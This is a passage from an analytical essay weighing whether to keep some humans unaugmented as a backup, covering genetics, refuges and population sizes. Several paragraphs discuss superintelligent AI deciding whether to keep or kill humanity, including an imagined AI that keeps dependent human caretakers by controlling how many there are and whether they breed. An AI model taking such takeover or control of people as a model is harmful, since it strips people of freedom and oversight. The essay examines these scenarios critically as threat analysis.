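benefit to relatives + benefit to the wider group > cost to the helper

where the benefit to relatives counts for less the more distantly they are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two benefits are 2 and 5 and the cost is 3. The gene can spread, because 7 is more than 3. But parents who design a child have little reason to count the benefit to the wider group. They compare 2 with 3 and leave the gene out. As with disease resistance, a choice that is good for each child is bad for everyone together. Biologists disagree about how much the benefit to the group has mattered in evolution, and many parents want a kind child even if kindness is costly, so this may not happen. If it did, unaugmented people would escape because nobody had selected their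 genes.

Unaugmented people would also give augmented people something to compare themselves with. But their own values would change too. Most people's views on slavery have changed greatly since 1700 without implants, and the unaugmented people of 2300 would probably disagree with us about many things.

### Whether people could restart civilisation

A backup population has to be able to rebuild as well as survive. A LessWrong commenter argued informally that people could do so, in a short comment on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. That post, written when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, is about persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously. The commenter suggested that both people and machines would have practical reasons to keep humans around for a while. Humans could reboot the system after a major setback, because "They have successfully booted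 things up once already." Other backups would probably be less well tested.

The commenter may have understated this, since people started farming independently in several parts of the world. But industrial civilisation has started only once, and our species existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. So we know people can build a civilisation, but not that they can do it quickly. Survivors with books and tools might be much faster. Observer selection also weakens the historical evidence, because only people in a world where civilisation got started could look back and call the method tested.

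*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) also argues that machines would have reasons to keep people. (Yampolskiy himself thinks AI is almost certain to wipe people out.) The paper asks a future AI to spare humanity, arguing that the AI will learn a great deal after it becomes powerful and may discover a use for people that it hadn't thought of. The AI could perhaps kill everyone and bring them back later, but that might take more resources than keeping them alive.

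Turchin (2021) also writes for machines to read in *Message to Any Future AI*, and he adds that an AI can reverse a decision to spare people but may not be able to reverse a decision to kill them. But he describes a way to keep the option open that takes far fewer resources than keeping people alive. An AI could store human DNA and historical records for billions of years and recreate people if it needed them. He estimates that a space base for a small group would weigh up to several thousand tons, while the information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of advanced storage, which is roughly a trillion times lighter.

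For most purposes, the archive would therefore be the better choice for the AI. Restarting a civilisation after every machine has stopped is an exception, because nothing would be left to read the archive, while living people don't need anyone to switch them on.

These people would have to want the AI repaired. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI that keeps a small number of humans as emergency caretakers. It controls how many there are and whether they have children, and it makes them so dependent on it for comfort and safety that they would rush to repair it. But the AI would want them for their ability to improvise, and too much control could destroy that. The writer also concedes that a superintelligence could almost certainly design machines to do the caretakers' job, and might decide that even a tiny risk of rebellion was too high.

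In Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, Gregory Stock argues that an AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues the opposite, that superintelligent AI with fully developed technology would have no practical use for humanity's future. Both could be right at different times, since an early AI that depends on fragile power stations might want human help but could later build better backups. One reader of the appeal to superintelligence replied in the role of the AI, promising to keep people only until it had worked out whether they were useful.

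So the restart argument gives machines a reason to keep people, but that reason may not last, and the people they kept might have very little freedom. The argument works better as advice to augmented humans, who would presumably want their civilisation back after a collapse and can't yet build an AI they trust to restore it.

### What would be lost even if augmentation worked

The arguments so far are for keeping unaugmented people as insurance. Some philosophers think it would be a loss if unaugmented people disappeared, even if nothing ever went wrong.

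In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but may have none for members of another. Gyngell gives the example of listening to Bach, which probably feels the way it does partly because of the limits of human minds. Someone with radically greater mental powers would experience the music differently. The same may be true of falling in love, laughing with friends or running a marathon. If we value a world that contains those experiences as we know them, we have a reason to want beings like us to continue.

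Agar objects only to radical enhancement, which Blackford explains as abilities far beyond those of Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt or Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Agar generally approves of improvements that stay within or close to what people can already achieve. His argument would therefore allow a reserve whose members were much healthier and cleverer than the average person today.

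Gyngell notes that, by Agar's reasoning, chimpanzees who could turn themselves into humans would have no reason to do it, yet many people think human lives really are better than chimpanzee lives. A reviewer of Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, objects that computers have already increased people's intellectual powers far beyond anything possible at the end of the eighteenth century, and asks whether someone who foresaw computers then would have been right to condemn them. Agar could fairly reply that a computer on a desk doesn't change how its owner hears Bach, but that reply gets weaker as the computer moves into the brain.

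Hoel argues that we can judge whether a future is good or bad only if we can recognise it as human. For example, we know what is wrong with murder among people, but it's hard to say what murder would mean for a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. He proposes judging a future civilisation by a "Shakespeare Test" of whether it could still appreciate Shakespeare's plays and whether its members' lives still resembled anything in them. He admits that what counts as human is subjective.

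Hoel's argument is weak where he calls a future a horror because we can't judge it. If we can't judge it, we can't know that it is bad. His argument does support caution, because we shouldn't risk everyone on a future when we can't tell whether it would be wonderful or terrible. A group that stayed human would leave at least one part of the future that we could understand well enough to hope for. Hoel wants humanity as a whole to stay human, so he might consider a small reserve a poor substitute.

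How much these losses matter depends on one's view of extinction. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes "equivalence" views, on which extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, from "further-loss" views, on which the end of humanity is a loss in itself. If the last biological humans uploaded willingly and painlessly, an equivalence view would give us no reason to regret it or to have kept a reserve for its own sake.

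Relying on Agar's argument also poses a practical problem. If he is right, radically enhanced people may see little value in the experiences that only unaugmented people can have, so they may not want to fund a reserve of unaugmented people to preserve those experiences. They would still have a reason to fund one as a backup that might save their own descendants, so anyone who wants a reserve to last would do better to use that argument.

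### Three ways to do it

The least demanding proposal is to leave people free to refuse augmentation, which requires no plan. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted a conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" and thought humanity might settle it by splitting in two. Blackford quotes his account, in which one section would develop "a fully balanced humanity" while the other groped its way beyond it. If enough people refused augmentation for different reasons, their refusals could preserve much of the variety Gyngell wants.

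But a right to refuse augmentation doesn't guarantee that enough people will use it to serve as a backup. Parents would be under pressure to give their children the same advantages as everyone else's, and employers might prefer augmented workers. If a tenth of each unaugmented generation stayed unaugmented (an invented figure) and births otherwise kept numbers steady, eight billion people would become 80,000 after five generations and 800 after seven, or about two centuries.

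A stronger proposal is to protect communities that refuse augmentation. They might need their own land and schools, doctors who could still treat unaltered bodies, and laws against discrimination. Agar fears that radically enhanced people could tyrannise the rest, so the communities might also need some power of their own. The Amish are a partial precedent. They decide as communities which technologies to accept, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force their children to attend school after the eighth grade.

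This fits Agar's argument well, because such communities would be living the kind of life he wants to preserve. But they would be less reliable as insurance, because nobody would have chosen them for their genetic variety or their ability to run a power station, and they might all live in the same region. They might also not want to restart the civilisation they had rejected.

A deliberate reserve could deal with those problems. A government or some other body would decide how many people it needed, where they should live and what they should know, and would keep recruiting when numbers fell. This version best fits the restart argument but is the hardest to justify. Adults could volunteer, but their children couldn't. If the children are allowed to leave and get augmented, the reserve could shrink as quickly as under free choice. If they aren't, whoever runs the reserve is holding them for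 other people's benefit and starts to resemble the AI's caretakers.

Paying people to stay unaugmented would help, and so would letting them take turns. If nobody could upload or get a brain implant before the age of forty, a large part of the population would always be unaugmented, but no one would have to remain so for life. Taking turns wouldn't work for gene editing before birth, because the editing can't be postponed until a person is forty. To keep a reserve in case edited genes failed, some parents would need to have children without the protection that other children were getting.

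## The case that augmentation protects the species better

A reserve of unaugmented people is worth having only if augmentation makes humanity more fragile. Some philosophers and researchers expect augmentation to make humanity safer, and they worry that people will give up one of their best protections by holding it back as a precaution.

### Whether engineering would make people too alike

Critics of genetic engineering fear that parents who edit their children's genes could expose humanity to the kind of disaster that struck California's Napa Valley in the late twentieth century. Growers there had planted their vines on a single type of rootstock, AxR1, because it resisted an aphid-like pest called phylloxera. The pest evolved a form that thrived on AxR1, and the growers lost about a billion dollars. Gyngell has the same worry about immune systems. Powell (2010), in *The Evolutionary Biological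 Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, argues that the critics are mistaken about how human variety works.

Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA. The genome has about three billion letters, so they differ in about three million places, and roughly 70% of those differences have no effect on survival or reproduction, which leaves perhaps 900,000 that do. Parents would pay to change traits they can notice, such as eye colour or attention span, so engineers would leave most of the variation alone. People who looked alike could still differ genetically, because many combinations of genes can produce the same trait. Powell says that everyone in a society could look like Barbie or Ken and still be as genetically varied as people are now.

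He also doubts that parents would all want the same things. Cultures disagree about beauty and virtue, and unusual traits can help people find a mate, as they do in many animals. If the rich got the technology first, their choices would spread slowly, because rich people tend to have fewer children. If a useful gene did disappear, people could restore it from a gene bank, as they can restore crops from the seed vault in Norway.

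These are good reasons to expect most human variety to survive, but one shared weakness could still leave everyone vulnerable to a new virus. If everyone had the same few immune genes, variety in the rest of their DNA wouldn't help much. Powell recognises that only some kinds of variety protect against disease, so he also considers what harm would follow if engineering did make people more alike.

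Powell thinks there would be little, because medicine and culture now do most of what natural selection used to do. Genetic variety can defeat almost any epidemic, but only through the deaths of people who lack resistance, until the survivors' descendants make up most of the population. That can take hundreds or thousands of years. Quarantine, clean water and vaccines work much faster and don't depend on anyone's genes. Engineers could also find out what protects resistant people and give it to others, including people who are already alive. They could also use genes from other species or design new ones.

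He also does not think a species' ability to evolve is always worth protecting. A lineage could survive by changing so much that it lost every human trait we value. Engineering could prevent that by keeping those traits as they are.

Defenders of a backup can reply that a pyrrhic victory is what they want to insure. Medicine is clearly better than waiting for selection if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, but avoiding extinction depends on whether anyone survives when medicine fails. Inherited resistance would still work if a disease spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, or struck after a collapse had left the gene banks without power.

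### The exception for immune genes

Powell concedes that genetic variety helps a population resist germs, and suggests deliberately preserving it in the parts of the genome that affect immunity. The major histocompatibility complex, for example, is a cluster of genes that helps the immune system recognise germs. The more versions of these genes a population has, the more kinds of germ its members can recognise between them.

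This relies on the same principle as a backup, that people should sometimes keep a trait because the species may need it later, even if most parents today would choose something else. It is also hard to reconcile with Powell's view that variety is safest when parents make their own decisions. If nearly all parents wanted the same immune genes, someone would have to stop them to preserve variety.

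Preserving the diversity of the MHC, a group of immune genes, doesn't require anyone to stay unaugmented. A government could forbid parents to edit the MHC and let them edit everything else. Nobody would have to live apart, and the burden would fall on everyone equally. This looks like a better precaution against new diseases than a separate reserve of unaugmented people. It wouldn't help if a faulty implant disabled its users, if uploads turned out not to be conscious, or if a popular edit elsewhere in the genome proved harmful.

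### Smarter people as a defence against AI

Another argument is that people may have to become more capable to survive superintelligence. Its best-known current advocate is the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he spent seven years at MIRI working on how to stop AI from destroying humanity, then concluded that he wasn't clever enough to solve the problem and that probably nobody was. He now promotes reprogenetics, the choosing or editing of future children's genes. He wants to make gains of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points possible.

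Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks building an AI that helps takes more understanding than building one that kills everyone. Developers can keep trying to build powerful AI until they succeed, but they may get only one chance to make it safe, so they need to work out how in advance. Greater human intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps the race to build AI. Smarter people might also cure diseases without superintelligence, which would remove one of the main reasons for building it.

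Benson-Tilsen adds a version of Bostrom's "reversal test". Anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would increase the risk should ask whether lowering it would reduce the risk. If neither change would reduce the risk, today's level must be the best one, which would be quite a coincidence. Benson-Tilsen takes it as obvious that lowering intelligence wouldn't help. I don't think it is, since a less intelligent species might have taken centuries longer to invent nuclear weapons or AI.

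Benson-Tilsen sets out the opposite case himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Progress in AI research may depend more on solving hard intellectual problems than progress in regulation does, so smarter people could speed up the research more than the regulation. Many of them would find AI work interesting and well paid, as clever people do now. He also assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone, so nobody could limit it to people who would use it responsibly. One commenter noted that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk.

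His answer is to enhance enough people that some will also have the other qualities needed, such as wisdom and persistence. If one person in a thousand has those qualities, ten thousand enhanced children would include about ten who have them and about 9,990 who are just as clever but lack them.

### The twenty-year wait

The programme's biggest problem is that children take a long time to grow up. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen accepts that his approach is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means AI that can improve itself and would probably take over soon after its creation.

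One estimate in the discussion of his work is that researchers could develop the technology in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion. The children would need another 15 to 20 years before they could contribute, so the first might start work between about 2046 and 2056. One commenter on *New cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post promoting the idea, thinks an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Another commenter guessed that the whole process would take about 50 years, because one cautiously modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried larger changes.

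Benson-Tilsen replies that even a slow programme could save many lives. Suppose that in each year there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already, and that it kills everyone when it does. Suppose also that enhanced people would end the danger in 50 years' time. If more funding let them do it in 40, humanity would survive in every case where AGI would have arrived between those dates. The chance of that is

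0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 12.9% − 7.7% ≈ 5%

With a 10% chance each year, the gain is still about one percentage point.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are generous. If AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the enhanced people have a 50% chance of preventing it, the gain falls from five percentage points to half a point. That would still save 40 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people, so the work may well deserve more money. But with the same 5% yearly chance, AGI has an 87% chance of arriving before year 40, too early for the programme to help, so relying on it would be a mistake.

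The case is much stronger if governments agree to pause AI development. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause only delays the danger unless someone uses the time to find a lasting solution. A 30-year pause would give enhanced children time to grow up. He also doubts that AGI is close, because he thinks today's systems owe most of their abilities to copying human work and are still poor at producing good new concepts. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 makes this view harder to believe.

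Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to do it if there were one. Without one, he doubts that enhancing adults would be faster. Researchers can learn which genes affect intelligence by studying living people, but they have no comparable data on how to make an adult brain much cleverer. Each experiment could take months or years, and adult brains are less flexible than children's.

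Defenders of a backup need to oppose this only if augmentation would have to become almost universal. If 100,000 brilliant people made AI safe, nearly everyone else could still be unaugmented. But a reserve of unaugmented people would add very little if superintelligence arrives within 15 years, because hardly anyone will be augmented by then.

### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some people would not mind if augmented descendants replaced us altogether. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, shows how replacement could even look like a duty. He starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that prospective parents should have the child who can expect the best life. Applied to the whole species, the principle implies that humanity should aim for the best possible descendants. Those might be posthumans, whose abilities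 and well-being would far exceed ours.

A strict utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being no matter who has it, could welcome human extinction if posthumans took our place. Six billion posthumans, each with twice the well-being of a human, would have more in total than eight billion humans.

Rueda lays out this argument to reject it. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to live side by side, perhaps violently. People alive today would also make sacrifices for posthumans who might never exist if, for instance, a nuclear war came first. And we don't know what posthumans would want, any more than a chimpanzee could plan a good life for a human. Posthumans might even decide that they should make way for still better successors.

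Rueda's objections to replacing everyone don't show that anyone should set up a reserve. But even a utilitarian who wanted posthumans to take over would have little reason to oppose a small one. Suppose 80,000 people stayed human in a population of eight billion, and each had half the well-being of a posthuman. Total well-being would be only one part in 200,000 lower than if everyone were posthuman.

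Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) makes a different case for posthumans, arguing that dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on where they came from. Posthumans could therefore have dignity without taking any away from us. This is a good answer to anyone who wants an unaugmented reserve because they think only unaltered humans have full moral worth. It doesn't address the case for a reserve as insurance, because people can respect their augmented neighbours and still worry that those neighbours all have the same faulty implant. On Bostrom's view, people in the reserve would also keep their dignity however far behind they fell.

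### Fairness to the people who stay behind

Falling behind could still make unenhanced people's lives much worse. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, points out that effective genetic enhancement has to happen in the embryo, so people can't update it later. If the technology improves quickly, children born in 2035 will have better enhancements than those born in 2030, and those born in 2040 will have better ones still, so people with older enhancements would fall behind along with unenhanced people. Sparrow expects employers to prefer the newest generation and thinks the date of a person's enhancement could become a new kind of social rank.

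A child in the reserve wouldn't have chosen to be unaugmented, and leaving at 18 would only partly help, because editing after birth reaches only some of the body's cells. If her parents had withheld protection against a serious disease, she could reasonably complain that they had used her as a backup for humanity.

Defenders of a backup can reply that edited children don't choose their genes either, and can't undo an edit that turns out to be harmful. While the technology is new, unedited children may even be better off. This reply gets weaker as edits build up a good safety record.

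A better reply is that the backup could rely on people who refuse augmentation for their own reasons. Augmented people would lose very little, because they would keep their enhancements and gain some insurance. This doesn't fully answer the complaint about children, since parents would still be refusing on their behalf, but parents already make many decisions their children can't reverse.

The reserve could also adopt each edit after a long delay, perhaps once the first people to have it had reached middle age. Children in the reserve would still be decades behind, but they would eventually get the protections that had proved safe. But the delay would reveal only faults that show up by middle age. An edit that made people vulnerable to a virus that didn't exist yet would still enter the reserve.

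### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how uniform augmentation would be. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, expects wide variety. Parents would need in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to have an edited child, and she thinks most couples who can conceive naturally wouldn't bother. Those who did might choose anything from musical talent to physical strength. She argues that enhanced people would become a separate species only under a totalitarian government that controlled reproduction. An interviewee in Noema's *Optimized Offspring* similarly says that choosing embryos will have no lasting genetic effect unless the rich marry only one another.

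If they are right, a large unaugmented population will exist without anyone planning it. But Kornienko also thinks that nearly all parents want healthy children, and uniformity could be most dangerous in immunity. Her prediction also depends on IVF remaining a burden, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it could become easier. Implants could become uniform even if nobody controlled reproduction, because most people bought them from the same company.

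The case for having some people who were never augmented is also stronger when an augmentation is harder to undo. Powell's gene bank could restore a lost gene to the next generation, but it might do little for adults who had developed without that gene. Surgeons might be able to remove an implant, but someone who had relied on it since childhood could struggle without it. An upload could not return to a body that no longer existed.

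Finally, a fault is much less dangerous if people notice it early. Suppose a genetic edit causes a fatal brain disease at age 50. Hardly any newborns have the edit in its first year, but the share rises by two percentage points a year. With 130 million births a year, more than three billion people would have the edit by the time the first of them fell ill.

Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics can mostly avoid such surprises by using gene variants that many people already have, because their effects should show up in existing data. That data is more reassuring about individual variants than about combinations that no living person has. Engineers might notice a bad update to implant software within an hour, but by then it could have reached every user.

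## Which disasters a backup population could survive

An unaugmented backup can save the species only from a disaster that kills augmented people and leaves some of the others alive. How much it reduces the risk of extinction depends on three probabilities:

- *c* is the chance of a disaster that kills everyone, augmented or not.
- *a* is the chance that augmentation destroys everyone who has it, if no such disaster comes first.
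- *u* is the chance that the unaugmented then die too.

The total risk is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *u*

Suppose *c* is 10%, *a* is 5% and *u* is 40% (all invented figures). If everyone is augmented, there is no backup population to survive, so *u* is effectively 100% and the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%. With a backup, the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 11.8%.

| Chance that the unaugmented die too (*u*) | Total risk | Reduction from having the backup |
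|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 4.5 points |
| 40% | 11.8% | 2.7 points |
| 80% | 13.6% | 0.9 points |
| 95% | 14.3% | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 14.5% | None |

A backup that always dies with the majority does not lower the risk at all, and even one that always survives leaves it at 10%, because it does not reduce *c*. For someone who puts *c* at 90%, the backup that lowers the risk by 2.7 points here would lower it by only 0.3.

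The formula treats *c* as fixed, but a policy against augmentation could change it. If enhanced researchers would have made AI safer, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, preventing their enhancement would raise *c*, and a rise from 10% to 12.8% would cancel the whole benefit. This objection is serious for a policy of keeping most people unaugmented, but minor for a reserve of a few thousand.

### Five disasters compared

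| Disaster | Does being unaugmented help? | Does isolation help? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the augmentation | Yes, a great deal | Only in the aftermath |
| Collapse of the machines people depend on | A little | It can help or hurt |
| A pandemic | Only if the germ exploits an engineered weakness | Yes |
| An indifferent superintelligence that uses up the planet | No | It gains some time |
| A hostile superintelligence | Only against attacks through implants | Only if the attacker is weak or soon stops |

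Unaugmented people would escape the direct harm from a faulty implant or a lethal edited gene, but they could still die in the social collapse that followed. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) points out that electricity, water, food and transport depend on one another, so a long failure of one can bring down the rest. People also have less reason to cooperate when they don't expect to deal with each other again. In his illustrative model, only one in fifty of the people alive just after a disaster survives the collapse. At that rate, a million unaugmented people would fall to 20,000. The ratio is largely guesswork, but *u* could clearly be high even if the fault harmed no unaugmented people directly.

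*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) gives a more hopeful account of the aftermath. Most disasters of this kind would leave houses, farms and grain stores standing, so survivors might lack organisation more than goods. A community that already worked together and knew how to farm would have a large advantage over scattered strangers.

Being unaugmented helps less if machines stop working, since people without implants depend on them too. Jehn's *No place to hide* summarises a review of 152 documents on how well different places could withstand global disasters. Regions that use little fertiliser or fuel should be able to keep producing food, and older power grids can return to manual control, as Ukraine's did. Isolation might keep looters away, but it also leaves people far from help. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, the forum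 analysis *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* finds it fairly unlikely that the remaining 800,000 would die out as a direct result.

Isolation works best against a pandemic. During COVID-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places had 194.3, according to Jehn. But a refuge doesn't have to be an island. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) studied China, which has land borders with 14 countries, and Western Australia, a state of 2.7 million people. By January 2022, Western Australia had reported 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people, while the United States had reported 255. China's low official figures are less trustworthy, but Baum and Adams think under-reporting doesn't change the overall conclusion. COVID-19 showed that large, ordinary societies can keep a virus out for two years, though it was far too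 mild to test whether the species could survive.

Being unaugmented would help only against a germ that exploited an engineered weakness. Against other germs, unaugmented people could be worse off than neighbours with engineered resistance. Beckstead also doubts that any pandemic would spare only the people in a special refuge, because someone would have to deliberately infect the most isolated peoples, such as by spraying them from crop-dusting aircraft.

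Neither precaution does much against an indifferent superintelligence, which would sooner or later destroy the habitat of all people, whether or not they had implants. Beckstead puts runaway AI among the "overkill" disasters, in which people in refuges would die anyway. If the AI cared slightly about people, it might move them into shelters, as Greenblatt imagines, but it could shelter augmented people just as well.

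A hostile superintelligence would want people dead, and having no implants would protect them only from attacks made through implants. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think an AI might leave small, harmless groups in remote places alone, though perhaps not forever. A well-prepared reserve would be in more danger because its members might be able to build a rival AI.

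Isolation would be much more useful against a weaker attacker. Turchin and Green imagine a large drone army that receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus and starts attacking people indiscriminately. People on a remote island without robots could survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition, but a superintelligence with its own factories would not run out of these supplies.

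Both kinds of superintelligence therefore belong mostly in *c*, which a backup can't reduce. A backup is valuable because it protects against faults in augmentation and against any pandemic or machine failure that augmented people are less able to survive.

### What a refuge could add

Researchers who study refuges have mostly had nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics in mind, but Hanson gives a reason for building them that also applies to augmentation. He compares two ways a very large disaster could affect a population. If everyone is equally vulnerable, a disaster strong enough to kill ten times as many people as exist leaves no survivors. If people vary a lot in how well they can resist it, he uses the formula

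1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

where *T* is the population, *S* is the strength of the disaster, measured as the number it could kill if the population were unlimited, and *D* is the number who die. When *S* is ten times *T*, *D* is ten-elevenths of *T*, and about 9% of people live.

Hanson extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and gets a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 if everyone is equally vulnerable. With the second formula, the risk is about 1 in 500,000, even though he counts fewer than a hundred survivors as extinction. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody has data on wars that large. But the comparison explains why refuges are worth considering only for disasters that some people can resist much better than others. A faulty implant is an unusually clear case, because people either have one or they don't.

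Proposed refuges range from simple to elaborate. Hanson imagines secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets a "gold standard" of complete independence from the Earth's surface, with people living underground, underwater or in space. Such a refuge would need people in it all the time, since nobody can predict when a disaster will come. It could make food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants, but the food might be less pleasant to eat. An underground refuge would have to get rid of its waste heat, perhaps into groundwater or ice, or the people inside would overheat.

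Sealed habitats are expensive. Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics* (2025) puts the cost of Biosphere 2, a complex of sealed glass domes in Arizona where eight people lived for two years, at $200 million, or $25 million per resident. At that rate, a habitat for 100 people would cost $2.5 billion and one for 40,000 would cost $1 trillion, although a larger habitat would probably cost less per person.

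Islands are already somewhat isolated. Turchin and Green's favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a scientific station of about 45 people, 3,000 sheep and no airport. The return trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. They suggest storing seeds, books and data on the most suitable islands, and perhaps selling places in a "backup crew" for humanity. They admit that tourists and rich owners arriving by air could bring in the disease the refuge is meant to keep out.

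Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much. He argues that a refuge would help only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when others couldn't. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because so many people already have some protection. In 2014 the United States alone had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carried crews of over 100 and could stay underwater for more than 90 days. He guesses that work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more good. Turchin and Green answer that even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth considering, especially when nobody has a working plan for dangers such as unsafe AI.

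Beckstead's doubt applies less to an unaugmented reserve in a world where nearly everyone else is augmented. If a fault shared by all the augmented people killed them, submarine crews and bunker staff would probably die too, and the reserve might be the only people left. His objection would apply in full, and a special reserve would add very little, if a tenth of humanity had refused augmentation anyway.

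### How many people it takes

Conservation biologists often use a rule of thumb called 50/500. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees, explains that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid rapid inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. It is usually well below the head count, because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. Inbreeding increases each generation by about

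1 ÷ (2 × effective size)

so an effective size of 50 gives an increase of 1%. *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* argues for doubling both thresholds.

Converting these thresholds into numbers of people requires the ratio of effective size to head count. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of about 0.1 across many species. At that ratio, effective sizes of 100 and 1,000 correspond to 1,000 and 10,000 individuals. Humans may need fewer. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, gives an effective size of 23,400 for a population of 40,000 people, a ratio of 0.585. At that ratio, the thresholds would be about 170 and 1,700 people.

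Most estimates specific to humans come from research on space travel, where a small group also has to survive without newcomers. *Computing the Minimal Crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the solar system and found that 98 people were enough. A crew of 25 couples died out in about half of the simulations when relatives could never have children together.

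The result depends heavily on the rules for having children. When Marin and Beluffi limited women to an average of two children each, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 had died out by about year 1300 of the voyage. Two children per woman weren't enough to make up for infertility and early deaths. The successful crews counted their population every year, let women have three children on average when there was room, and stopped all new pregnancies when the ship was 90% full. A free community would be unlikely to accept such control, so it would need more than 98 people. And if the crew of 98 succeeded in all of 100 simulated voyages (the study's standard number), the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

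*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) reaches a similar number, 110, by a different method. It compares the hours of work a Mars settlement would need with the hours its members could provide. A larger group can share buildings, machines and specialists, so each person has less to do. At 110 people, the available hours just cover the work. The calculation does not cover the health of later generations.

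Other estimates are much lower or higher. *HERITAGE* (2017) reports that the anthropologist John Moore suggested 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a Mars simulation in which 22 people were enough, but the simulation covered only 28 years and counted a colony of ten as a success. *Mars Colonization* cites Impey's estimate that a lasting colony needs at least 5,000 people. Smith considers a few hundred far too low and recommends 40,000.

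| Estimate | People | What they have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Mars simulation | 22 | Keep at least ten people alive for 28 years |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Survive 6,300 years with strict control of births |
| Hanson | 100 | Repopulate the Earth, starting as hunter-gatherers |
| Salotti | 110 | Do all the work of a Mars settlement |
| Moore | 150–180 | Survive a 200-year voyage |
| Impey | 5,000 or more | Keep a colony going for the long term |
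| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Stay healthy for five generations, despite a severe catastrophe |

Hanson assumes the figure of 100, based on evidence that groups of about 70 people first settled Polynesia and the Americas. Those founders had room to multiply, and a group that grows quickly loses much less genetic variety than one that has to stay small, such as a crew on a voyage lasting centuries. But other small groups may have died out without leaving any descendants to study.

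Survivors also have to find one another. Hanson thinks many thousands might be necessary if they were scattered around the world and couldn't travel. So a sensible minimum seems to be several thousand people in a few places that stay in contact, and tens of thousands would be safer. Finding that many among eight billion is probably easier than making sure they can look after themselves.

### Skills, seeds and supplies

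A hundred people can't run an industrial society. Hanson thinks they might not even manage farming at first, so he suggests stocking refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they use. He expects humanity to recover within 20,000 years. Early farming populations doubled about every thousand years, so 100 people could grow to about 100 million in that time. Starting with 10,000 farmers would shorten the recovery by about 6,600 years.

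Salotti puts the typical life of vehicles, computers and robots at about ten years, so a reserve would need tools that its members could repair and replace. It would also need crops whose seeds it could save from one harvest to the next. Many modern crops are hybrids, whose seeds don't reliably produce plants like the parents. Survivors on Kerguelen might never be able to leave, because it has no large trees for building ships.

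New Zealand shows how hard self-sufficiency is, even for a rich and remote country. In a separate essay, Jehn (2026) describes a study that found the country made the ingredients for none of its ten most-used medicines. Another study found that farming the free space in a typical New Zealand city would feed only about a fifth of its people. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, warn that failures in trade, energy and manufacturing could cause rapid social breakdown there, even though the country could probably grow enough food.

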